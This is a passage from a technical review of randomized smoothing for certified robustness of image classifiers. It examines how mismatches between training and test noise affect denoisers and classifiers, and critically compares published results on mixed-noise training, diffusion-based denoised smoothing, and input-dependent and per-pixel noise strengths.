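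The result is relevant to the suspicion that batch normalisation causes part of the mismatch penalty in classifiers, because the bias-free networks also omit the part of batch normalisation that subtracts stored averages. Additive constants like these evidently cause much of the denoisers' failure at new noise strengths, but the experiment removed all of them at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of batch normalisation. The same change would be easy to make in a base classifier. Without constants, multiplying the input by a positive number would multiply every class score by that number and leave the label unchanged. Training such a classifier at σ = 0.25 and testing it at σ = 0.50 would show whether removing the constants also helps classifiers.

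Recent work by Markou agrees with the denoising result. Markou trained a small bias-free network, which has no additive constants and about 0.8 million parameters, on noise strengths up to 0.25. The root mean square error of the restored pictures was about 0.036 at strength 0.25, and it rose without any sudden failure to 0.072 at 0.59 and 0.10 at 0.78. The noisy input at strength 0.78 had an error of about 0.43. But Markou tested only one trained network and did not train a version with additive constants, so the result confirms that such a network can handle noise stronger than it was trained with but doesn't show that the missing constants are the reason.

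The network also does not closely follow the ideal formula. In the formula, the correction E[x|y] − y is the gradient of a single function, so input pixel i must affect output pixel j exactly as much as input pixel j affects output pixel i. Markou found large departures from this symmetry and therefore interprets the network's correction as only a local approximation to the ideal one.

Mohan and colleagues also report that bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise generalised well to uniform noise. This result and the equal tolerances that Rusak and colleagues measured suggest that Gaussian-trained networks lose little performance when the test noise is uniform, provided they can handle noise of that strength.

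### Denoisers and unfamiliar kinds of noise

Denoisers do worse on other kinds of noise. In *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained several denoisers only on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale, then tested them on noise that depends on brightness, noise correlated between neighbouring pixels, and mixtures of several noises. They argue that denoisers overfit the training noise because recognising its pattern is easier than learning what pictures contain.

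Their remedy is to hide about 80% of the pixels at random during training. The network has to fill them in, so it cannot succeed just by detecting noise. They also hide a random part of the network's internal signals, which makes training more like testing, when no pixels are missing. The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained baseline on 24 photographs. Scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (dB), where a gain of 6 dB halves the error.

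| Test noise | Baseline | Masked training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speckle, mildest | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| Speckle, strongest | 24.4 | 29.1 |
| Poisson, mildest | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| Poisson, strongest | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| Mixture, mildest | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| Mixture, strongest | 21.4 | 26.9 |

Poisson noise, like speckle noise, depends on brightness. The baseline deteriorated much faster as the noise grew, which suggests that it did poorly partly because the noise was stronger than in training. For pixel values around 0.5, the speckle noise had a strength of roughly 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the training noise.

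One of the test noises had almost the same strength as the training noise. Chen and colleagues made it by averaging Gaussian noise over blocks of three by three pixels, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels similar and reduces its strength from 45 to 15. SwinIR, a well-known denoiser, scored 27.4 dB on this noise. It scores 35.3 dB on the same photographs with ordinary Gaussian noise of strength 15, according to published results that Markou collected. SwinIR therefore removed about 70% of the error from the ordinary noise it was trained on, but only about 27% from the averaged noise.

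The two figures come from different training runs. Even an ideal denoiser would remove the averaged noise less well, because smoothing over neighbouring pixels no longer cancels it. Masked training reached 28.8 dB, so SwinIR could have done somewhat better, but nobody knows how much of the eight-decibel difference is avoidable.

For smoothing, this change of noise differs in kind from a switch between Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, which are all independent from pixel to pixel and unrelated to the picture. When the noise in neighbouring pixels varies together, averaging them no longer helps, and a network that relies on averaging will fail even if it does not depend on the distribution of the noise at individual pixels.

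Chen and colleagues also trained SwinIR to remove Gaussian noise from microscope images of stained tissue, and found that it could remove Gaussian noise from ordinary photographs too. They take this as evidence that the network recognises the noise and has learned little about the content of images. But tissue images and photographs share small-scale features, such as edges and smooth areas, and these are often enough to remove weak noise. The formula for the ideal denoiser depends on the density of noisy images as well as the strength of the noise, and a rough model of small patches may be good enough for both kinds of image.

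Their measurements inside the network are more direct. When the baseline received the same pictures with Gaussian noise and then with Poisson noise, the signals in its deep layers had little in common. With masked training, the signals were much more similar. Ordinary training may give the deep layers a procedure specific to Gaussian noise. But the difference in signals could also be a consequence of the denoiser's failure rather than its cause, since a denoiser that leaves noise in its output must carry that noise through its last layers.

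The value of matched training is clearest in the experiment with real smartphone noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise scored 32.1 dB, and masked training raised this to 33.0 dB. Training from scratch on just two pairs of noisy and clean smartphone photographs gave 38.4 dB, about half the error of the Gaussian-trained network. Training first on Gaussian noise and then on the two pairs gave only 37.1 dB. The best result, 39.1 dB, came from masked training on clean pictures followed by masked training on the two pairs. The test set had only ten images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, though the six-decibel gap is unlikely to be.

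### Restoring a picture and naming it

A noise mismatch that greatly increases a denoiser's error need not greatly increase a classifier's, because a denoiser must get every pixel right and a classifier only one label. In the single-pixel example, a denoiser built for noise of strength 0.25 made large errors at 0.50 because it kept 39% of the deviation from the mean when it should have kept 14%. Both percentages put the estimate on the same side of the mean. If the label depends only on whether the original value is above or below the mean, a classifier would therefore give the same answers with this denoiser as with one built for 0.50.

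Denoising an image before classifying it can even make the label worse. Suppose each image is a single number. Class A makes up 30% of the images, all equal to 0. Class B makes up the other 70%, split equally between −1 and 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, an observed value of 0 comes from class B with probability 59%, so the Bayes classifier chooses B. But the ideal denoiser returns the average of the possible clean values, weighted by their probabilities. That average is 0, the value of a class A image, so a classifier that treats the denoised image as clean would choose A.

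Training on labels therefore does not directly reward a network for restoring the image internally. Denoising may still be a useful intermediate step, since removing noise from small patches would help with every class, and developers sometimes place a separate denoiser in front of a classifier for certification. The denoising studies show that convolutional networks can learn to denoise and that what they learn can be specific to the training noise. Yang and colleagues suspected that their classifiers contained a "de-noising process". These studies make that plausible but do not show that it is true.

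To test whether a noise-trained classifier removes noise internally, researchers could train a simple linear map to reconstruct the clean image from each layer's activations, and another to reconstruct it directly from the noisy input. The maps have to be simple because a powerful decoder could learn to remove the noise itself. If the clean image were easier to recover after several layers than from the input, the network would have removed some of the noise and not merely learned to tolerate it. Repeating the test with a different noise of the same strength, without retraining the maps, would show whether that ability depends on the training noise.

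## Smoothing systems that face more than one noise

Some smoothing systems have to work under several noises. They may certify against two kinds of attack that call for different noises, or vary the noise from image to image or pixel to pixel. Their developers can train one network on a wider range of noise, remove most of the noise before classification, or train the network together with the noise. A few experiments on these systems measure the effect of a mismatch directly, but many of the reported improvements have several causes.

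### One network under Gaussian and uniform noise

Gaussian noise is the usual choice against attacks measured by Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), and uniform noise is better against attacks measured by the ℓ1 norm. To cover both, *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) certifies each image twice, once with each noise, and combines the results.

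They also applied this scheme to networks trained on a single noise, and the published results amount to a small cross-noise test. The table gives clean accuracies for a 110-layer network (ResNet-110) on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with training and test noise of equal strength.

| | Gaussian test noise, σ = 0.25 | Uniform test noise, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian test noise, σ = 0.50 | Uniform test noise, σ = 0.50 |
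| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 76.4% | 76.6% | 64.8% | 65.2% |
| Trained on uniform noise | 44.6% | 86.4% | 14.8% | 79.4% |

Each network did better than the other on the noise it was trained with. But the two differed greatly in how much they depended on that noise. At σ = 0.50, the uniform-trained network's accuracy fell from 79% to 15% under Gaussian noise, which is close to guessing. The Gaussian-trained network lost no accuracy under uniform noise.

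We would expect this asymmetry from the many-pixel example. A rule that checks for values outside the limits of uniform noise fails under Gaussian noise, whereas a rule suited to Gaussian noise works equally well under both. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show which rules the networks learned.

They also qualify Yang and colleagues' finding that every network did best on the noise it was trained with. Here the Gaussian-trained network did slightly better on uniform noise, though only by two images out of 500 at σ = 0.50. If Yang and colleagues' test included uniform noise, their Gaussian-trained network may have done only very slightly worse on it.

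A ResNet-110's first-layer filters are as small as those in Yang and colleagues' Wide ResNet. Large first-layer filters therefore can't be the only reason Gaussian training carried over to uniform noise in Rusak and colleagues' experiments.

Even so, Gaussian training worked much less well for uniform noise than training on uniform noise itself. At σ = 0.50 it gave 65%, compared with 79% for matched training. The average certified ℓ1 radius, counting wrongly labelled images as zero, was 0.41 instead of 0.57.

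### Changing the strength on either side

Nandi and colleagues say their experiments disprove the advice to train and certify at the same noise strength. For example, a network trained on Gaussian noise at strength 1.00 had a clean accuracy of 45.9% and an average certified ℓ2 radius of 0.492 when tested at that strength. Testing the same network at 0.80 raised these to 47.0% and 0.531.

This doesn't show that 1.00 is the best training strength for test noise of 0.80. Their matched networks at 0.73 and 0.84 reached 56.0% and 50.6% clean accuracy, so a network trained at 0.80 would probably reach about 53%, with an average radius of about 0.52. On that estimate, matched training gives about six points more clean accuracy than training at 1.00, but a slightly smaller average radius.

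The other example used consistency regularisation, an existing method that penalises a network when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image. A network trained this way at 0.25 and tested at 0.30 had a clean accuracy of 72.8% and an average radius of 0.584. Interpolating between the matched networks at 0.25 and 0.37 gives 72.9% and 0.588 for a network trained at 0.30. Testing with noise 20% stronger than in training therefore seems to have barely reduced this network's accuracy or radius.

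They also fixed the test noise and changed the training noise, which is the more useful comparison for a developer. The two alternatives were Gaussian noise 1.32 times as strong as the test noise, and a sum of Gaussian and uniform noise with the same overall strength as the stronger Gaussian. Each cell gives clean accuracy and average certified ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10.

| Gaussian test noise | Trained on the test noise | Trained on stronger Gaussian noise | Trained on mixed noise |
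| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | 77.6%, 0.429 | 68.0%, 0.391 | 75.2%, 0.450 |
| σ = 0.50 | 64.2%, 0.508 | 56.9%, 0.526 | 61.3%, 0.560 |
| σ = 1.00 | 45.9%, 0.492 | 37.7%, 0.477 | 45.7%, 0.592 |

Matched training gave the highest clean accuracy at every noise strength, while training on mixed noise gave the largest average radius. Clean accuracy requires only a majority of the votes, but a large radius requires nearly all of them, so the best training noise can depend on which measure matters more to the developer.

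In the middle column, a network trained at 0.33 reached 68% accuracy when the test noise was 0.25. Matched results at nearby strengths suggest that it would reach about 73% with test noise of 0.33. The weaker noise seems to have made the network less accurate, even though it hides less of the picture. Adding noise to each copy to restore the training strength might have improved the network's clean accuracy. The system would then be smoothing at 0.33, so by the same interpolation its average radius would also have risen, from 0.39 to about 0.47. The network trained at 1.00 behaved differently, gaining accuracy when the test noise fell to 0.80. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

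The last column is also hard to interpret because Nandi and colleagues trained their own models for 300 passes through the data but ran the baselines with code that other researchers had released, so the amount of training may differ. The mixed noise is also almost Gaussian in shape. Its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is −0.22, compared with 0 for Gaussian noise and −1.2 for uniform noise. Nandi and colleagues credit the thinner tails with making training more stable, but a gain of four to eight percentage points is large for such a small change in shape.

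### Training on the sum of two noises

The full system trains on the mixed noise and adds a penalty. Write δ_N for Gaussian noise of strength s, δ_U for uniform noise of strength 0.87s, and δ_NU for a sum of two such noises, which has strength 1.32s. If F(z) is the network's list of class probabilities for a noisy image z, the loss is

L = CE(F(x + δ_NU), y) + β·[KL(F(x + δ_NU) ‖ F(x + δ_N)) + KL(F(x + δ_NU) ‖ F(x + δ_U))].

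CE is the cross-entropy loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. β, usually between 2 and 4, sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty trains the network to produce similar outputs under all three noises. Nandi and colleagues describe it as enforcing similarity between training and inference noise, but it doesn't change the noises themselves.

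At test time, the system takes one vote with Gaussian noise and another with uniform noise.

- If the two labels agree, it returns that label with the larger of the two radii for each kind of attack.
- If one vote abstains, the other decides.
- If the labels differ, it abstains.

The larger radius carries a weaker guarantee than usual. An attack whose size is between the two radii could change one of the two labels, and the system would then abstain instead of returning its original answer.

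A mismatch is especially harmful here because it makes the two votes disagree. With the uniform-trained network at σ = 0.50, the combined classifier was right on only 37% of images, compared with 79% for the uniform vote alone.

The next table compares systems with a clean accuracy of about 60% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Test noise | Average ℓ1 radius | Average ℓ2 radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
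| Gaussian, 0.62 | Gaussian, 0.62 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Gaussian, 0.57, with consistency regularisation | Gaussian, 0.57 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Mixed noise with the penalty | Gaussian, 0.60 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Mixed noise with the penalty | Gaussian, 0.60, and uniform, 0.65 | 0.783 | 0.742 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary Gaussian training comes from the penalty. Adding it to training on mixed noise raised the average ℓ2 radius under the same Gaussian test noise from 0.570 to 0.742 and lowered clean accuracy from 61.8% to 59.3%. That comparison isolates the penalty's effect but doesn't show that the penalty works by removing a noise mismatch. Consistency regularisation produced nearly the same radius with a single matched noise, so rewarding similar predictions across noisy copies may be enough to explain the gain. Replacing δ_N and δ_U in the penalty with further samples of the mixed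 noise would distinguish between the two explanations.

The additional ℓ1 gain, from 0.742 to 0.783, comes from the second vote. Not every network gains as much. For a network trained with Gaussian noise and consistency regularisation at 0.50, a second vote raised the average ℓ1 radius only from 0.702 to 0.720, although that test used uniform noise no stronger than the Gaussian noise.

Nandi and colleagues also tried each half of the penalty alone, on 500 images. The average radii were 0.770 for ℓ1 and 0.746 for ℓ2 with only the Gaussian half, and 0.778 and 0.710 with only the uniform half. Removing the uniform half did little harm, but removing the Gaussian half noticeably reduced the radius under Gaussian noise. This agrees with the asymmetry between the two single-noise networks, though the differences are small for a sample of this size.

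### Putting a denoiser in front

A developer can also leave the classifier alone and remove the noise first. Salman and colleagues proposed this in *Denoised Smoothing*, as a way to certify existing classifiers that had never trained on noise. With D for the denoiser and h for the existing classifier, the base classifier becomes

f(x + δ) = h(D(x + δ)).

The certificate still holds, because the proof allows any base classifier f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that Salman and colleagues got better results by training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's predictions than by training it to restore pixel values. This agrees with the earlier observation that the best restoration need not lead to the best label.

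Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with an existing diffusion model. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In training, it receives images with different amounts of Gaussian noise, together with a number t that identifies the amount. A noisy training image has the form

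x_t = √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise of strength 1 and ᾱ, which depends on t, is the share of the signal's variance that remains.

Randomized smoothing produces x + δ, with noise of strength σ and no shrinking of the image. Multiplying by √ᾱ gives √ᾱ·x plus noise of strength √ᾱ·σ. To match the form above, √ᾱ·σ must equal √(1 − ᾱ), so

σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ, or ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²).

At σ = 0.5, ᾱ is 0.8 if both systems use the same pixel scale. If the diffusion model's pixel values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the same noise has σ = 1.0 on that scale, so ᾱ is 0.5.

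The system looks up the step t with this ᾱ and asks the model for its estimate ε̂ of the noise. It then subtracts the estimate in one go:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ)·ε̂)/√ᾱ.

Removing the noise in many steps would take longer and let errors build up.

One denoiser can therefore serve many test strengths. The diffusion model takes the noise strength as an input, which is always available because the smoothing system adds the noise itself, whereas a noise-trained classifier has its training strength built into its weights. The diffusion model still depends on the noise being Gaussian, since it was trained only on Gaussian noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested it only with Gaussian noise and the correct strength, so their results don't show how well it would work with Laplace or uniform noise, or with a wrong value of t.

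### The mismatch that denoising leaves

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs still doesn't receive ordinary photographs. Substituting the formula for x_t into the one for x̂ gives

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The denoised image is the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this difference a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs are distributed differently from its training data. In 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the distance between original and denoised images grew with σ, both in pixel values and on a measure designed to track how different two images look to people.

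A better denoiser would reduce this shift but not eliminate it, because even an ideal denoiser returns an average of the possible originals, which is usually blurrier than a real photograph.

One remedy, which Carlini and colleagues had already used, is to continue training the classifier on denoised images with their correct labels. This is noise augmentation with a denoising step before the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by searching for noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify.

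1. Draw ordinary Gaussian noise ε and add it to the image at the chosen strength.
2. Denoise the image and compute the classifier's loss.
3. Change each value of ε by 0.1, up or down, in the direction that increases the loss (0.05 on ImageNet).
4. Add the changed noise to the original image, denoise again, and train the classifier on the result.

The table compares these approaches on CIFAR-10, all with 110-layer classifiers. The top row repeats Cohen and colleagues' results for networks trained on matched noise without a denoiser. The other rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested 500 images.

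| | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy, σ = 0.50 | Clean accuracy, σ = 1.00 | Certified at radius 1.0, σ = 0.50 | Certified at radius 1.0, σ = 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No denoiser, trained on matched noise | 77% | 66% | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Denoiser, standard classifier | 78% | 62% | 39% | 23% | 16% |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on denoised images | 79% | 73% | 62% | 43% | 38% |
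| Denoiser, classifier trained on hard denoised images | 76% | 75% | 60% | 47% | 42% |

The second and third rows nearly isolate the effect of a mismatch, because they share a denoiser and an architecture and differ only in the classifier's further training. That training raised clean accuracy by less than one point at σ = 0.25, by 11 points at 0.50 and by 23 points at 1.00. The gain grew with σ, as expected if denoising errors cause the loss of accuracy. A denoiser therefore removes most of the need for noise training at low noise levels, but not at high ones.

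Comparing either of these rows with the top one is less informative, because the diffusion model is a large network with its own training. The improvement over Cohen and colleagues may come as much from what it learned in training about images as from better-matched inputs.

The search for hard noise mainly increased certified accuracy at larger radii. At radius 1.0, the gain was about four points at both σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, while clean accuracy rose at one noise strength and fell at the other two. Each figure comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about two points. On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 54% with the standard classifier, 59% with ordinary denoised images and 64% with hard ones. These figures come from only 100 images.

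Hedayatnia and colleagues attribute the gain to better handling of extreme denoising errors. The method may also be a form of adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks by including them in its training data. Changing every noise value by 0.1 hardly affects the strength of the noise, but at σ = 0.50 on CIFAR-10 it moves the noisy image about 2.8 in a direction chosen to fool the classifier. The smoothed classifier never draws its noise this way, so training noise that deliberately differs from the test noise did better here than matched random noise, at least at larger radii.

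### A different strength for each image

Using one noise strength for every test image is a compromise, because images that are hard to recognise need weak noise to get the right label at all, while easy ones could have a larger certified radius under stronger noise. Choosing a strength σ(x) for each image x could avoid this compromise, but it invalidates the usual certificate, which assumes the same strength for the original and altered images. An attacker who alters the image can also change σ(x), so the noisy copies of the two images would differ in spread as well as position.

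Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much the noise strength σ may vary between images. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.500, which would give a certified radius of about 1.5 if σ were fixed. If a neighbouring image uses a σ less than 0.953 times as large, such as 0.475, the vote share alone can't certify that neighbour, however close it is. The limit is 0.973 for a vote share of 90%, and 0.994 for ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels with a vote share of 99.9%.

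The reason is again the narrow spread of noise lengths in high dimensions. A base classifier could distinguish noise strengths of 0.500 and 0.475 by length alone and switch its label, and the proof must cover such a classifier.

Real networks can be much less sensitive to noise strength than the limit allows. The network that Nandi and colleagues trained with consistency regularisation at 0.25 apparently lost nothing when the test noise rose by 20%. The limit describes the greatest dependence on noise strength that is mathematically possible, and a certificate based only on vote shares can't use a network's actual tolerance.

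Súkeník and colleagues also designed a slowly varying noise strength that stays within the limit, and found that it eased some problems of fixed strengths but needed improvement. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) later reported that this design certified 18% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for the fixed strengths of Cohen and colleagues.

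*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the limit by letting the noise strength change only in jumps. If every image within distance R_σ of x gets the same strength as x, the ordinary proof applies inside that region. The system therefore runs randomized smoothing twice.

1. A small network, the estimator, chooses among strengths of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 by majority vote over noisy copies. The estimator always uses noise of strength 1.00, so its choice has an ordinary certified radius R_σ.
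2. A second vote classifies the image at the chosen strength, with certified radius R_c.
3. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Each vote gets half the permitted chance of error, which hardly changes the radius. Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each training image at every candidate noise strength to approximate its certified radius, then trained the estimator to favor strengths with larger radii.

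The classifier uses a diffusion model as its denoiser, so it can work at all three noise strengths without retraining. The table lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed strength 0.25 | 87% | 57% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed strength 0.50 | 73% | 49% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Fixed strength 1.00 | 48% | 32% | 25% | 14% | 5% |
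| Chosen for each image, same classifier | 68% | 41% | 29% | 13% | 4% |
| Chosen for each image, adapted classifier | 71% | 45% | 34% | 18% | 7% |

Sun and colleagues stress that their system, unlike any fixed strength, works across all radii. This is true in that it combines fairly high clean accuracy with some large certificates. But the fixed strength of 0.50, without adaptation, did better than even the adapted system at every radius in the table except 2.0.

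A perfect estimator would do at least as well as the best fixed strength at every radius, since it could always choose the strength with the largest radius for the correct label. The shortfall must come from poor choices of strength or from a small R_σ. Limiting the choice to 0.25 and 0.50, with no adaptation, worked better. Clean accuracy was 78%, five points higher than with a fixed strength of 0.50, but certified accuracy was one to three points lower at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. This version can't certify very large radii.

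Sun and colleagues trained the classifier further on denoised images, using the noise strength that the estimator had chosen for each image. On CIFAR-10 they also retrained the estimator, so the improvement has two causes. On ImageNet they kept the same estimator, which isolates the effect of training the classifier further: clean accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 40% to 48%. Even when the denoiser is given the noise strength, the classifier evidently still benefits from training on denoised images, as Hedayatnia and colleagues also found.

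Their system also outperformed the earlier Multiscale system at most radii, including 45% against 39% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The two systems differ both in how they choose the strength and in which component they adapt, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes. In another variant, the estimator sends each image to a network specialised for the chosen strength, so one classifier doesn't have to handle every strength.

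The second vote increases certification time by about 60%, from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 20 hours on the same processor. For ImageNet, just measuring the radii of the training images took 42 hours on 128 processors.

### Different noise for each pixel

Noise can also vary within an image. Hong and colleagues multiply the noise at pixel i by a factor s_i and may add a fixed offset m_i. If ordinary noise with the same vote share would give a radius R, the certificate covers every alteration v for which the vector with entries v_i/s_i has length at most R. It therefore allows larger changes to pixels with stronger noise. An ordinary radius has to hold in every direction, so it is R times the smallest s_i. Weaker noise on an important pixel can raise the vote share but also reduce the guaranteed radius.

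They choose the factors using a fixed pattern with less noise near the centre of the picture, a single pattern learned for a whole dataset, or a small network, the generator, that produces a new pattern for every image. With a learned pattern, the generator and the classifier train together. The loss combines the classifier's cross-entropy on the noisy images with a reward for making either the average factor or the smallest factor large.

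The noise changes during training, but the classifier always trains on the noise that the system currently produces, so training is matched by design. The main experiments compare complete systems, and none of them tests a classifier on a pixel pattern that it did not train with.

The reported gains are largest when the generator makes a new pattern for each image. On CIFAR-10, this version certified 77% of images at radius 1.0 and 65% at radius 2.25, compared with 22% and 4% for Cohen and colleagues. But Hong and colleagues compute the noise from the clean image and use it for every altered version. A deployed system receives only the altered image, so the generator may produce different noise, which the certificate doesn't cover. Hong and colleagues defend using the clean image by arguing that certification always concerns a particular clean input. Ordinary smoothing, however, doesn't have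 this problem, because it uses the same noise for clean and altered images.

This gap is serious because the offsets can be as large as the full range of a pixel, and Hong and colleagues observed large ones where the noise was strong. In principle, a generator that recognises a ship could add a ship-like offset to every copy. The vote would then be nearly unanimous even under heavy noise, but an attacker could change the result by making the generator misclassify the ship as a frog. We don't know whether the trained generators do anything like this, so the very high accuracies are not evidence that the classifier itself has become more tolerant of noise.

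A fixed pattern or one learned for the whole dataset avoids the problem, because every image gets the same noise. But these patterns gave much smaller gains in ordinary certified radius. The learned pattern brought a modest improvement, and the fixed pattern reduced performance on CIFAR-10.

A simple mismatch test would be to train a second classifier on even noise of the same overall strength, then test both classifiers under both the even and the patterned noise. Each pixel's noise would still be Gaussian, so any penalty would come from how the strength is spread over the image.
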